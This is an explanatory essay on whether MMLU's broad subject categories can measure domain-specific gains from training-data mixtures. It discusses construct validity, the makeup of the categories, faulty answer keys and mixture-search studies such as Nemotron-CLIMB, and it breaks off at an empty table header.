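# Can broad benchmark categories such as MMLU's STEM and social sciences measure domain-specific gains from training data?

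## What a claim of a domain-specific gain asserts

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Most of its abilities come from the text its developers train it on, so they choose that text carefully. They often report that a certain choice made a model better in a certain field, such as science or law. Their evidence is usually a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. One widely used benchmark, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), has questions in four broad categories: STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), the humanities, the social sciences and "other".

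When new training text raises a model's score in one of these categories, developers may claim a domain-specific gain, meaning that the text improved the model more in one domain than in others. Such a claim can include several assertions that need separate evidence, so whether a category score can support it depends on what it asserts.

### Training text and its proportions

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers train a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. At each step, a training program compares the model's prediction with the word that actually follows and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make that word more likely. In continued pretraining, developers train the pretrained model further in the same way on another body of text, usually much smaller and more carefully chosen. They measure the amount of text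 in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *CLIMB*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025) pretrained their models on 10 trillion tokens and then continued on 40 billion, 1/250 as many.

The data mixture is the set of proportions in which developers combine sources or topics of text. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, give the usual formal definition. Divide the text into n parts and give each part i a weight kᵢ, where no weight is negative and all the weights add up to 1. Training then draws text from the blend

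P = k₁P₁ + k₂P₂ + … + kₙPₙ,

where Pᵢ is the distribution of text within part i. The best mixture is the one that yields the model with the smallest error on held-out material, which developers keep out of training for this purpose. Researchers in this field call the parts "domains", but the parts are often just data sources. A "domain" in a mixing study need not be a field of knowledge like economics.

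Because the weights add up to 1, raising the weight of one source means lowering the weight of others. If developers raise economics textbooks from 5% of the mixture to 20%, they must take 15 percentage points from other sources. A better social-science score may come from the added textbooks, or from the removal of poor web text from which the model learned little. Giving a small source much more weight can also mean repeating it, and *LinMix* (2026), a paper on choosing mixtures, notes that repetition brings diminishing returns after a few passes.

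Training a full-size model on every candidate mixture would take too much compute, so developers train small proxy models to predict how a mixture will work on a larger one. *LinMix* describes an approach in which developers train a set of proxies, each on a different mixture, fit a formula that predicts performance from the mixture weights, and pick the mixture with the best prediction. Some other methods use the proxy's best mixture directly for the large model, which assumes that mixtures rank in much the same order at both sizes. Chen and colleagues warn that proxies only approximate the larger model and inevitably introduce some bias. A gain that developers have seen only in proxies is therefore a prediction about the larger model.

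### Four options and a floor of 25%

In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) assembled MMLU from 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions, 14,079 of which form the test set. The benchmark's smallest labelled sets are its 57 subjects, such as econometrics. To test GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, they compared the probabilities it assigned to the letters A, B, C and D after each question and took the most likely letter as its answer. The score is accuracy, the percentage of correct answers.

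A model that guesses will get about 25% right, so 25% is the real zero of the scale. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the four options. If it knows 20% of the answers, it will guess a quarter of the remaining 80% correctly and score 40%, with half of that score coming from guesses.

Scores near this floor can be erratic. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 averaged between 24.9% and 26.0% across the whole test, which is at or close to what guessing would produce. But in the social sciences they scored 30.9%, 21.6% and 25.6%, in order of increasing size. The drop of about nine points from the smallest model to the next is unlikely to reflect a loss of knowledge about society.

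### One sentence, four assertions

Consider the sentence "this data mixture improves social sciences by 5%". It is a simplified version of a result in the abstract of Diao and colleagues, who report a 5% improvement over random sampling. It reads like a single finding, but it asserts or implies four things:

1. The score really rose.
2. It rose more than other scores did.
3. The category measures the domain.
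4. The improvement will show in use.

To establish that the score really rose, a reader first has to know whether "5%" means percentage points or a relative increase. From a starting score of 40%, a rise of five percentage points gives 45%, while a relative rise of 5% gives only 42%. Under the know-or-guess simplification, the share of answers the model knows goes from 20% to about 27% in the first case and about 23% in the second. The reader also needs to know what the score is being compared with. More training of any sort will often improve a model, so the fair comparison is with a matched control, which is a model trained identically, on the same number of tokens, but without the domain data. The difference between the two models also has to be larger than chance alone would produce. Researchers do not routinely check this. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025),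 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A real rise in a category's score may still have nothing to do with the domain. If the social sciences go up by five points and STEM, the humanities and "other" do too, the training mixture has made the model better in general. An uneven rise may also come from general improvement. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the largest GPT-3 with UnifiedQA, a much smaller model that had already been trained on other question-answering datasets. UnifiedQA scored higher in every category, by 3.5 points in STEM, 4.8 in the humanities, 5.8 in "other" and 6.2 in the social sciences. The two models differ in too many ways for this to count as an experiment on training data, but general practice at answering questions is a plausible cause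 of the lead. Nobody designed that practice for social science, yet the social sciences showed the largest difference.

A claim of a domain-specific gain also treats a higher score in the category as an improvement in the domain. "Social sciences" labels a set of exam-style questions, but most readers will take it as the name of a field. Kearns (2025) makes the same point about mathematics in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, arguing that users and policymakers care much less about how a system does on a particular mathematics benchmark than about whether it can do mathematics. A model might answer more social-science questions correctly because it has learned economics and politics, but also because it has become better at reading long questions or eliminating implausible options, or because its training text contained some of the questions.

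Someone who reads that a model has improved in the social sciences may also prefer it for drafting a policy brief or checking a survey analysis. These tasks belong to an application domain, a field of work in which people would use the model. Unlike MMLU questions, they don't come with four options, one of which is correct. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in their review used complete real-world tasks.

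Evidence for one of these assertions gives little support to the others. A category score could predict a model's usefulness in a policy office quite well even if nobody could say what ability it measured. Conversely, *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that even when a claim about a model's capability is well supported, applying the benchmark result in practice needs separate justification.

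### Four kinds of validity

Schools and psychologists faced these problems long before language models existed, and they discuss them under the term validity. Four forms of validity matter here.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the ability that testers say it measures. If an arithmetic test consists of long word problems, a pupil who can add and divide but reads slowly will do badly, and the score will partly measure reading. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that construct validity must be examined whenever no outside standard or defined body of questions is fully adequate to define the quality being measured. Knowledge of social science has no such standard or body of questions against which to check MMLU.

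Testers therefore check how closely different measures agree. *Convergent validity* means that a measure agrees with other measures of the same ability. Pupils who do well on a multiple-choice reading test, for example, should also tend to write good essays about what they have read. *Discriminant validity* means that a measure agrees less with measures of different abilities. The reading test should agree more closely with the essays than with an arithmetic test. If the reading and arithmetic tests rank pupils the same way, the school has little reason to report separate marks.

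*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) requires both kinds of validation, and illustrates this with a test of "social intelligence" that failed. In the 1930s R. L. Thorndike examined it alongside a test of mental alertness. Three parts of the social test correlated with one another at only .30, .23 and .31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Their correlations with the alertness parts that used the same kind of task were .31, .48 and .47. The parts meant to measure social intelligence therefore had more in common with the alertness test than with each other.

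Campbell and Fiske concluded more generally that every score reflects both the ability being tested and the method of testing. All four MMLU categories use the same four-option format, so a model that becomes better at the format can gain in all of them. Scores in the four categories may agree partly for that reason. They may also agree because of a general factor, a single underlying ability that accounts for most of the agreement between scores on different subjects.

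*Criterion validity* is the degree to which a score predicts performance on the outcome that matters. Cronbach and Meehl mention a school that replaces dictation with a multiple-choice spelling test. The school wants pupils who can spell when they write, so it should check whether pupils who pick out the right spellings also produce them when the teacher dictates. For a language model, the equivalent of dictation would be writing a policy brief or a survey analysis, with competent people judging the result.

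Only some benchmark builders supply this kind of evidence. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 35.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with others of similar phenomena, a first step in checking convergent validity, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), Freiesleben asks for a nomological network, not just separate checks. This is an explicit theory of how abilities relate to one another and to observable scores. For a social-science mixture, developers would predict before training which scores should rise together and which should stay the same. A confirmed prediction would be valuable because it could have been wrong.

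### Validity belongs to the interpretation

Whether MMLU is valid depends on how its scores are interpreted and used. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint guidelines of three American associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement (AERA, APA and NCME), treats validity as a matter of interpreting scores for a particular use. For example, the same mathematics test may be a sound way to decide which course a pupil should take next but a poor way to judge the teacher, so evidence for the first use does not transfer to the second.

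*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this view to AI, using the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. That result is reasonable evidence that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but weak evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence it needs. The running example can be extended in the same way, from "answers more of MMLU's social-science questions correctly" to "knows more social science" to "will be more use to a policy analyst", with each step requiring further evidence.

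### The case for broad categories

Developers still have good reasons to use these scores. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because free text is notoriously difficult to grade and has no standard metric. A computer can mark thousands of four-option questions without human judgement, which is very useful in mixing studies because they have to score every proxy in the swarm. The scores are also comparable across papers. The *MMLU* page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the benchmark as a frequent headline indicator in reports on new models and adds that scores by discipline can reveal strengths and weaknesses. The questions are public, so an outsider can repeat the measurement.

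Another advantage of the four broad categories is their size. They average about 3,500 test questions each, so one answer moves a category's score by about 0.03 points. The smallest subjects have 100 test questions, so one answer moves their scores by a full point.

Salaudeen and colleagues criticize many benchmark claims, but they also note that when a new training procedure improves results on several benchmark tasks, it tends to improve results on a new, real-world task as well. This pattern gives some reason to think that a broad improvement has practical value. It gives less support to a claimed gain in a single category, because it concerns methods that improve results across several tasks.

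A category score best supports claims that stay close to what was measured. To claim that "compared with a matched control, this mixture raised accuracy on MMLU's social-science questions from 40% to 45%", a researcher needs a fair comparison and adequate statistics, but not a theory of what social-science ability is. In the framework of Salaudeen and colleagues, construct and criterion validity are trivially satisfied when the thing claimed is the thing measured. Even then, it remains uncertain whether the test covers the relevant material and whether the result would hold for questions in another format.

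## How the subject groups were made and what is in them

Graduate and undergraduate students collected MMLU's questions by hand from free online sources. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, these included practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination, a US test for postgraduate admissions, and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Other questions came from undergraduate courses or from material for readers of Oxford University Press books. The researchers do not describe a syllabus that the students had to cover, so each category's content depends largely on what examiners and publishers had put online. That may not match what a social scientist or an engineer has to know.

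Some subject names combine a field with a level of study. "Professional psychology" draws on practice questions for the psychology licensing exam, while "high school psychology" resembles the Advanced Placement exams that American pupils take. Fourteen subjects have "high school" in their names, six have "college", four have "professional" and one has "elementary". School-level questions make up just over half of both STEM and the social sciences, but only 13% of the humanities and none of "other". Comparing a model's scores in two categories therefore means comparing levels of study as well as fields. The labels are also a poor guide to difficulty for a model, since GPT-3 scored 47.4% in college medicine and only 29.9% in elementary mathematics.

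### The reasons for four categories

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the humanities as using qualitative analysis and analytic methods rather than scientific empirical methods, and social science as the study of human behaviour and society. For STEM, they give examples and say the subjects require knowledge of empirical methods, fluid intelligence and procedural knowledge, such as knowing how to carry out a calculation. "Other" contains subjects that do not fit neatly elsewhere or that lack thousands of free questions. Taken literally, the last criterion would put nearly every subject in "Other", because only professional law has more than 1,000 test questions.

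The humanities are thus defined by a shared method, the social sciences by a shared object of study, and STEM by a shared set of demands. These criteria can conflict. Econometrics is a social science because it studies the economy, but it relies on equations, as many STEM subjects do. The researchers report no statistical test of whether the subjects in a category measure a common ability.

The table below combines their list of subjects with the question counts in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, a 2024 study of errors in the benchmark by Gema, Leang and colleagues. That study's copy of the test set has 14,042 questions, slightly fewer than the original paper reports.

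| Category | Subjects | Test questions | Contents, with number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 19 | 3,153 | mathematics and statistics 1,064; physics and astronomy 640; biology 454; computing 412; chemistry 303; electrical engineering 145; anatomy 135 |
| Humanities | 13 | 4,705 | law 1,763; moral questions 1,241; history and prehistory 930; philosophy 311; logic and fallacies 289; world religions 171 |
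| Social sciences | 12 | 3,077 | psychology 1,157; economics 742; politics and security 538; sociology 201; geography 198; human sexuality 131; public relations 110 |
| Other | 13 | 3,107 | health 1,505; miscellaneous 783; business 719; global facts 100 |

Several placements would surprise someone who knows only the category names. Econometrics is a social science, but one of its questions gives the equation yₜ = 0.2 + 0.4yₜ₋₁ + uₜ, where u averages zero, and asks for the mean of y. This can be solved with school algebra, because the mean m must satisfy m = 0.2 + 0.4m, which makes it about 0.33. Formal logic, where a typical question asks whether two lines of symbols are equivalent or contradictory, is a humanities subject. Public relations and human sexuality, whose topics include pregnancy, are social sciences, while marketing and human aging are in "other".

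History questions can depend heavily on reading comprehension. One quotes the English Act of Supremacy of 1534 at length and asks what Parliament wished to argue. A model that got better at following long, old-fashioned sentences could score higher on such questions without learning any history.

Content like this may partly explain an odd result in Weights & Biases' *Automatically filtering data targeting MMLU Subsets*, which describes an experiment in selecting training text for particular fields. Text selected for mathematics and science produced the best social-science scores, ahead of text selected for social science. But economics makes up only a quarter of the social-science category, and econometrics less than 4%, so the mathematics in these subjects is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

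Most health and business subjects are in "other". A developer who adds medical text to a data mixture would have to look for the gain in the "other" score, which also depends on accounting and on a subject called "miscellaneous". That subject supplies a quarter of the group's questions, on topics from agriculture to pop culture. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, left it out of their analysis of MMLU because its questions were too varied to form a coherent domain.

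### Where anatomy belongs

The MMLU paper lists anatomy under STEM. So does the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks, in a copy of its settings on the model and dataset sharing site Hugging Face (*Add files using upload-large-folder tool*). Another list of MMLU subjects on Hugging Face puts anatomy in "other". STEM has 3,153 questions with anatomy and 3,018 without it.

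The averages in the MMLU paper seem to have been calculated with anatomy in "other". GPT-3 scored 40.8% in the humanities, 50.4% in the social sciences, 36.7% in STEM and 48.8% in "other", with an overall average of 43.9%. Weighting those four scores by the number of questions gives 43.8% with anatomy in STEM and 43.9% with it in "other". The same calculation for UnifiedQA gives 48.8% and 48.9%, and the published figure is 48.9%. Rounding of the category scores is too small to explain either difference. The paper's list of subjects and its table of results therefore appear to use different groupings.

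Whether anatomy counts as STEM makes little difference when a developer scores two models with the same program. It matters more when the developer compares a new STEM score with one from someone else's paper. If a model scores 20 points higher on anatomy than on the rest of STEM, including anatomy raises its STEM score by almost 0.9 points.

### Averaging over questions or over subjects

There are two common ways to turn subject scores into a category score. Suppose subject s has nₛ questions and the model answers a proportion aₛ of them correctly. Averaging over questions gives

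(n₁a₁ + n₂a₂ + … + n_K a_K) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K),

where K is the number of subjects in the category. Averaging over subjects gives

(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_K) / K.

The first formula gives subjects with more questions more influence, and the second weights all subjects equally. Hendrycks and colleagues report weighted averages, and the harness settings on Hugging Face also weight subjects by size.

The choice between averaging over questions and averaging over subjects matters most in the humanities. Professional law has 1,534 questions and moral scenarios has 895, so these two subjects hold 52% of the category's questions. In an average over the 13 subjects, they would count for only 15%. Suppose a developer adds legal text to a mixture, and the model's score rises by 10 points in professional law but falls by 2 points in each of the other humanities subjects. The humanities score would rise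 by 1.9 points if averaged over questions but fall by 1.1 points if averaged over subjects, so the developer could truthfully report either that legal text had improved the humanities or that it had harmed them.

Each question in moral scenarios describes two short episodes and asks in which of them the main character does something clearly wrong. The four options are the four combinations of "wrong" and "not wrong". Hendrycks and colleagues say this format substantially hindered UnifiedQA. The subject makes up nearly a fifth of the humanities score, so that share depends partly on whether a model can handle an unusual format.

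Psychology is the largest field in the social sciences, with 38% of the questions. If a model gained 2.7 points in the two psychology subjects and nothing elsewhere, its social-science score would rise by one point.

Neither averaging over questions nor averaging over subjects is right for every purpose. Xie and colleagues argue that totals over all questions do not summarise performance fairly when subjects differ so much in size. Averaging over subjects gives a 100-question subject as much influence as one with 1,534, although the smaller subject's score varies far more by chance. Developers can avoid most of this problem by publishing the subject scores with the category score and stating which average they used.

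### Questions with faulty answers

Some of MMLU's questions have a wrong answer in the key or do not have exactly one right answer. Gema and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from each of the 57 subjects. Fourteen experts checked them, looking for the original source where they could. They first judged whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct and whether it matched MMLU's key. The researchers estimated from these 5,700 questions that 6.49% of the whole test set is faulty.

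Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 of the 100 questions. The answer key was wrong in 33 of them. Logical fallacies had 26 faulty questions, college chemistry 25, professional law 18 and human sexuality 17. The experts found no faults in nine subjects, including philosophy, management and college physics. Many chemistry questions were faulty because they had lost an option when someone copied them from their source, and one econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that isn't included.

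Weighting the subject rates by size gives an error rate of about 3.9% for STEM, 3.8% for the social sciences, 8.5% for the humanities and 8.7% for "other". Professional law accounts for more than two-thirds of the estimated errors in the humanities, so the humanities figure depends heavily on one sample of 100 questions. The true rate in professional law could plausibly be between about 11% and 26%.

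A wrong answer key can hide a real gain, because a model that learns the right answers from good virology text will lose points wherever the key is wrong. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 60% on virology as a whole and 91% on the questions without faults. Virology is only about 5% of the "other" group, but it is one of the more obvious subjects for a developer who wants to measure medical knowledge.

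In professional law and formal logic, Gema and colleagues found that models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. They suggest that the models may have memorised the questions during pretraining, since a model should not be able to work out a wrong answer. That evidence is fairly weak for these two subjects, because most of the faulty questions had more than one correct option, and a model can choose the one marked correct without having seen the question before.

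### How others have grouped the same knowledge

Researchers who needed a clearer link between scores and fields have regrouped MMLU's subjects. *Global MMLU* (2024), a multilingual version, keeps STEM, the humanities and the social sciences but splits "other" into "medical" (seven subjects), "business" (four) and a remainder containing only global facts and miscellaneous. *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* (2025) makes law a separate domain and combines biology, chemistry and health, whose subjects come from three of MMLU's four categories. A model's "domain score" can therefore change when researchers group the subjects differently.

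Later benchmarks have more groups. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) has 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines, including law, health, business and engineering. It starts from MMLU, removes questions that its builders considered trivial or wrong, and adds questions from a website of STEM problems and from TheoremQA and SciBench, two collections of science and theorem questions. These additions add more to the technical disciplines than to law or history. A developer who sees a gain on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro has tested the model on many of the same questions twice.

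*SuperGPQA* (2025) covers 285 graduate disciplines, arranged in three levels from broad to narrow, including fields that earlier benchmarks had neglected, such as light industry, agriculture and service work. The finer scheme lets researchers look for a gain in a much smaller area, but the groups still vary widely in size. Science has 9,838 questions and management has 501, so an average over all questions would give science almost 20 times as much weight as management.

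Humanity's Last Exam, from 2025, consists of questions that no model its builders tested at release answered correctly, as Hudson (2026) notes in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*. This difficulty makes it useful for comparing the strongest models. Mathematics is its largest group, and the humanities and social sciences share a single group. The exam is therefore unsuitable for the running example of a social-science mixture, because it has no separate social-science score that could show an improvement.

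### What the categories leave out of working life

None of these schemes is based on what people do at work. The next table matches four application domains with the MMLU subjects closest to them.

| Application domain | Closest MMLU subjects, with number of questions | Category | Examples of what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | professional medicine 272; clinical knowledge 265; college medicine 173; four other health subjects 795 | other | interviewing patients, reading scans, following up treatment |
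| Law | professional law 1,534; international law 121; jurisprudence 108 | humanities | drafting, legal research, the domestic law of other countries |
| Finance | professional accounting 282; macroeconomics 390; microeconomics 238; econometrics 114 | other and social sciences | lending, investment, analysing company filings |
| Engineering | electrical engineering 145 | STEM | civil, mechanical and chemical engineering; design and testing |

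Engineering has the thinnest coverage. It is one of the four fields STEM is named for, but it accounts for less than 5% of the category's questions, while mathematics and statistics account for a third. A STEM score could rise noticeably without any change in a model's accuracy on engineering questions. Hendrycks and colleagues mention finance as one of the business topics in "other", but none of the 57 subjects has that name. To measure finance, a developer would have to combine subjects from two categories.

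MMLU has more questions on law than on any other profession. Gema and colleagues point out that the professional law questions assume American law without stating it, and that the accounting questions likewise assume American practice. A gain on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a model would be better at advising a client in Germany.

Medicine has the widest range of subjects, and some of its questions resemble real cases. In one, a 33-year-old man has low blood calcium after thyroid surgery, and the model must say which damaged vessel explains the findings. A doctor would have to work out the same thing, but only after noticing that something was wrong and deciding which tests to order. The model gets the test results and four possible answers. The question contains only text because Hendrycks and colleagues designed the benchmark for models that could not process images.

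Occupational databases offer a more systematic way to find such gaps. The best known is O\*NET, a US government resource that lists the activities involved in about a thousand occupations. Hudson, of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, assigned 452 public benchmarks to O\*NET's 41 general work activities. MMLU was assigned to three: analysing information, judging the quality of things or people, and updating and applying knowledge. Physical and managerial activities had no public benchmark. Hudson assigned MMLU as a whole, by judging what it mainly measures, so the results don't show whether its STEM and social-science questions match different activities.

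In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match individual tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents (systems that act in an environment such as a web browser) to O\*NET's occupations and activities. On a sample of 90 tasks, the model's matches agreed with human annotators' about 90% of the time. Most of the tasks belonged to computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of American jobs. Management accounted for 1.4% of the examples, architecture and engineering for 0.7% and legal work for 0.3%, although people do most of the work in these fields on computers. The study did not include MMLU, which has a large law section, so the gaps in exam-style tests are different. But a developer who turns from MMLU to agent benchmarks for evidence about legal or engineering work will find few relevant tasks.

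Even a benchmark that starts from business cases can leave most of a job untested. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) counts how many of each occupation's relevant O\*NET activities have at least three questions. The count is 2 out of 10 for economists and 1 out of 11 for survey researchers. Three recent models averaged 88% on the questions relevant to economists, but that high score covers only a fifth of the job's relevant activities. Coverage is only a first condition for a claim about an application domain, since a model may still fail at activities the benchmark covers.

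### Too easy for the best models, still useful for small ones

When MMLU appeared in 2020, the largest GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8%. Hudson reports that leading models now consistently exceed 90%. A model that got every sound question right and every faulty one wrong would score about 93.5%, so little of the remaining gap to 100% reflects missing knowledge. In Hudson's scheme for combining benchmarks, a test loses weight as the scores of the ten best recent models converge, so a saturated test like MMLU eventually counts for almost nothing.

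Developers who study training data mostly work with much smaller models, for which the test is still hard. In the results that Hendrycks and colleagues collected, four sizes of Flan-T5, a family of Google models, score between 29.5% and 49.3%. From the smallest of these to the largest, scores rise by 26.8 points in the social sciences, 25.4 in "other", 16.4 in the humanities and 11.5 in STEM.

The content of STEM probably explains some of the difference. Nine of GPT-3's ten weakest subjects were STEM subjects that rely on mathematics or calculation, and such subjects make up much of the category. A developer testing a new data mixture on models of this size should therefore expect social science scores to change more than STEM scores, even if the mixture favours neither.

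## How training-data studies use the categories as target and yardstick

Training-data studies use category scores in three ways. A score can be a search target that researchers try to raise by changing the data mixture. It can be a progress measure that shows whether one model answers more of the same questions correctly than another. It can also be evidence of expertise, when researchers conclude from it that a model knows more about a field. NVIDIA's social-science result combines all three uses.

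### How Nemotron-CLIMB chooses a mixture

Web text has no subject labels, so Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CLIMB*, first sorted it into groups. They took the best-rated part of a large collection of filtered web pages and used an embedding model to turn each document into a list of numbers. Documents with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a clustering algorithm could sort them into 1,000 groups. The researchers dropped groups that scored poorly on measures such as educational value, which left 240, and merged neighbouring groups into 21 clusters totalling 800 billion tokens.

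These clusters do not correspond to fields of study. In a later dataset that Diao and colleagues built by the same method, for example, the cluster with the largest weight (28%) combines technology, mathematics, legal content, human rights, energy efficiency and industrial equipment.

The search for a good mixture of the 21 clusters has three rounds:

1. The researchers draw 64 mixtures at random, favouring those in which a few clusters have most of the weight. They train a proxy model on each and score it on the target questions. Then they fit a predictor, made up of many small decision trees, which estimates the score from the weights.
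2. The predictor ranks mixtures that nobody has tried. The researchers pick 32 from near the top, train 32 more proxies and refit the predictor on all 96 results.
3. They do the same with 16 more mixtures, and the refitted predictor then gives the final choice.

After general pretraining, the target model trains on 40 billion tokens in the chosen proportions. The main experiments use proxies with 350 million parameters to choose the data for targets with 350 million and 1 billion. Training one proxy takes about 45 GPU hours and training the larger target takes about 6,400, so all 112 proxies together take less GPU time than one run of the larger target.

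The predictor ranks mixtures well. Its ranking of mixtures that Diao and colleagues held back had a correlation of 0.94 with the proxies' real ranking. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CLIMB Data Curation*, a guide for people running the search themselves, describes benchmark performance simply as the signal for choosing the next mixtures. The search would run the same way on any other number, so its success is no evidence of what a social-science score means.

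### One score for each mixture

For the domain experiment, Diao and colleagues ran separate searches for STEM, the humanities and the social sciences. Each search tried to raise accuracy on the category's validation questions, which MMLU keeps apart from the test for choices of this kind. The measure of success was accuracy on the same category's test questions. These are the results for the 350-million-parameter model:

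| Mixture tuned for | STEM | Humanities | Social sciences | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 28.67% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Humanities | not reported | 29.56% | not reported | not reported |
| Social sciences | not reported | not reported | 39.36% | not reported |

At 1 billion parameters, the social-science mixture scored 41.79%, up from 40.18% for the mixture that the first round alone would have chosen.

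Using separate questions for the search and the test prevents a mixture from scoring best only because it suits the questions used to select it. But both sets have the same format, so a mixture can do well on both by making the model better at answering exam questions.

Judging by the scores, the "5%" in the abstract almost certainly means percentage points. The 350-million-parameter model scored 34.87% in the social sciences with random sampling, and the tuned mixture scored 4.5 points higher, a relative gain of 12.9%. With 62-million-parameter models, the score rose from 27.40% to 32.43%, a gain of 5.0 points, or 18.4% in relative terms. Under the know-or-guess simplification, the share of questions that the 350-million-parameter model answered without guessing rose from about 13% to 19%.

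Random sampling is a fairly easy baseline to beat, though, because it gives each of the 21 clusters the same weight, just under 5%, whatever the cluster contains. Diao and colleagues also tried a simpler search, in which they tested random mixtures directly on the target model and kept the best. With the same computing budget, it reached 38.39% at 350 million parameters. Trying a number of mixtures and keeping the best one therefore accounts for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points. The three-round search adds about one more, which may be within noise.

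The scores missing from the table matter more to a claim of domain-specific gain than the scores it includes. The researchers present the experiment as a way of developing a "domain-specialist model", but they report each mixture's score only on the category they tuned it for. To show that the social-science mixture produced a specialist, they would also need its STEM and humanities scores.

Diao and colleagues' main experiment gives some reason to expect that the other scores rose too. In that experiment, the search targeted three tests of everyday reasoning and school science. At 350 million parameters, the final mixture beat random sampling by an average of 3.0 points on those tests and 2.3 points on three tests not used in the search. One of those three, ARC-Challenge, is a harder version of a target test and rose by 4.3 points, while the other two rose by 1.4 and 1.3. They take this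 as a sign that the method generalises well. It also suggests that part of the gain in each category was general.

The tuned mixtures match the categories only loosely. The STEM mixture gives 61% of its weight to a cluster on biology, genetics, astronomy and climate science, and 36% to one on physics and materials. The physics cluster was also among the three most important for the humanities. That cluster may contain humanities text not covered by its label, since the labels come from a language model's summary of 100 documents per cluster. Alternatively, careful explanatory writing may help with exam questions in any subject.

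Diao and colleagues describe MMLU as having three domains and leave out "other", so their experiment lacks most of MMLU's health and business questions. They acknowledge that the broad categories may not fully reflect real-world applications, and that they have not yet evaluated the method in high-stakes domains such as finance or healthcare.

### Mixtures for whole benchmarks

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts web pages by 24 topics, such as health or history, and 24 formats, such as tutorials or academic writing. A person can check what each category means. The researchers had a large language model label a sample of pages, and trained small classifiers on those labels to sort a corpus of 200 billion tokens. They then trained 512 proxy models on different mixtures of topics, and did the same for formats.

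These proxies had only 50 million parameters. Models of that size can do little better than guess on MMLU, so their accuracy would barely distinguish a good mixture from a bad one. Wettig and colleagues instead measured how well each proxy predicted the text of the correct answer. This measure can improve before a model starts to choose the right option, so it's a more sensitive search target than accuracy.

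They tuned mixtures for MMLU as a whole, for HellaSwag (a test of commonsense reasoning) and for the average of the two. The topic mixture for MMLU raised science and technology from 4.1% of the text to 26.3% and health from 6.5% to 14.0%, and cut finance and business from 7.5% to 3.3%. A developer who tunes for MMLU could therefore get a higher score from a model trained on less than half as much text about finance. The HellaSwag mixture raised home and hobbies from 5.9% to 16.5%.

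The researchers then trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters on these topic mixtures and scored each model on both benchmarks:

| Topic mixture tuned for | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| neither (original corpus) | 30.3% | 57.5% |
| MMLU | 32.3% | 52.7% |
| HellaSwag | 30.1% | 60.1% |
| both | 31.4% | 56.2% |

The MMLU mixture gained 2.0 points on MMLU and lost 4.8 on HellaSwag. The HellaSwag mixture gained 2.6 points on HellaSwag and left MMLU almost unchanged. A general improvement would have raised both scores, so it can't explain either result. NVIDIA could have laid out its domain experiment the same way, with categories in place of benchmarks.

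Even so, these results do not show which fields the MMLU gain came from. The MMLU mixture raised the score on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, by 8.0 points, four times its gain on MMLU. With so much added science text, most of the benefit may have gone to science questions. Scores by category would help show whether it did, but Wettig and colleagues report only the MMLU total.

They also found that a filter can change the mixture unintentionally. Training on pages chosen by FineWeb-Edu, a filter that selects for educational value, gave a score of 34.3% on MMLU, higher than any of the tuned mixtures on their own. When the researchers copied only the filter's proportions of topics and formats and chose pages at random within them, the score was 33.2%, which preserved 73% of the filter's gain. If a developer filters for quality and then reports a better STEM score, much of the improvement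 may therefore come from a shift towards scientific text.

### Inferring a method's preferences from category gains

Ma, Dang and Liao (2026), in *AC-ODM*, use the categories only after training. Their method adjusts the mixture while the model learns. A small neural network sets the weights of the 22 sources in The Pile, a public collection of text that includes Wikipedia, computer code and medical papers. It receives a reward for each source i:

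Wᵢ = gᵢ · (sum of gⱼ over all other sources j)

Here gᵢ is the gradient for source i, which describes how training on its text would change the model's parameters. The dot product measures how far two such changes point in the same direction. A source gets a high reward when training on it also helps the model predict text from the other sources. The reward doesn't use MMLU and favours text that is useful in general.

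Ma and colleagues report a 27.5% improvement in MMLU accuracy over an earlier method. Unlike NVIDIA's "5%", this is a relative gain. Accuracy rose 6.5 points, from 23.5% to 30.0%, and the earlier method scored slightly worse than random guessing.

They give category scores for two versions of their method. One learns the data mixture while training the 1-billion-parameter target model, and the other learns it beforehand on a 410-million-parameter proxy model.

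| | STEM | Social sciences | Humanities | Other |
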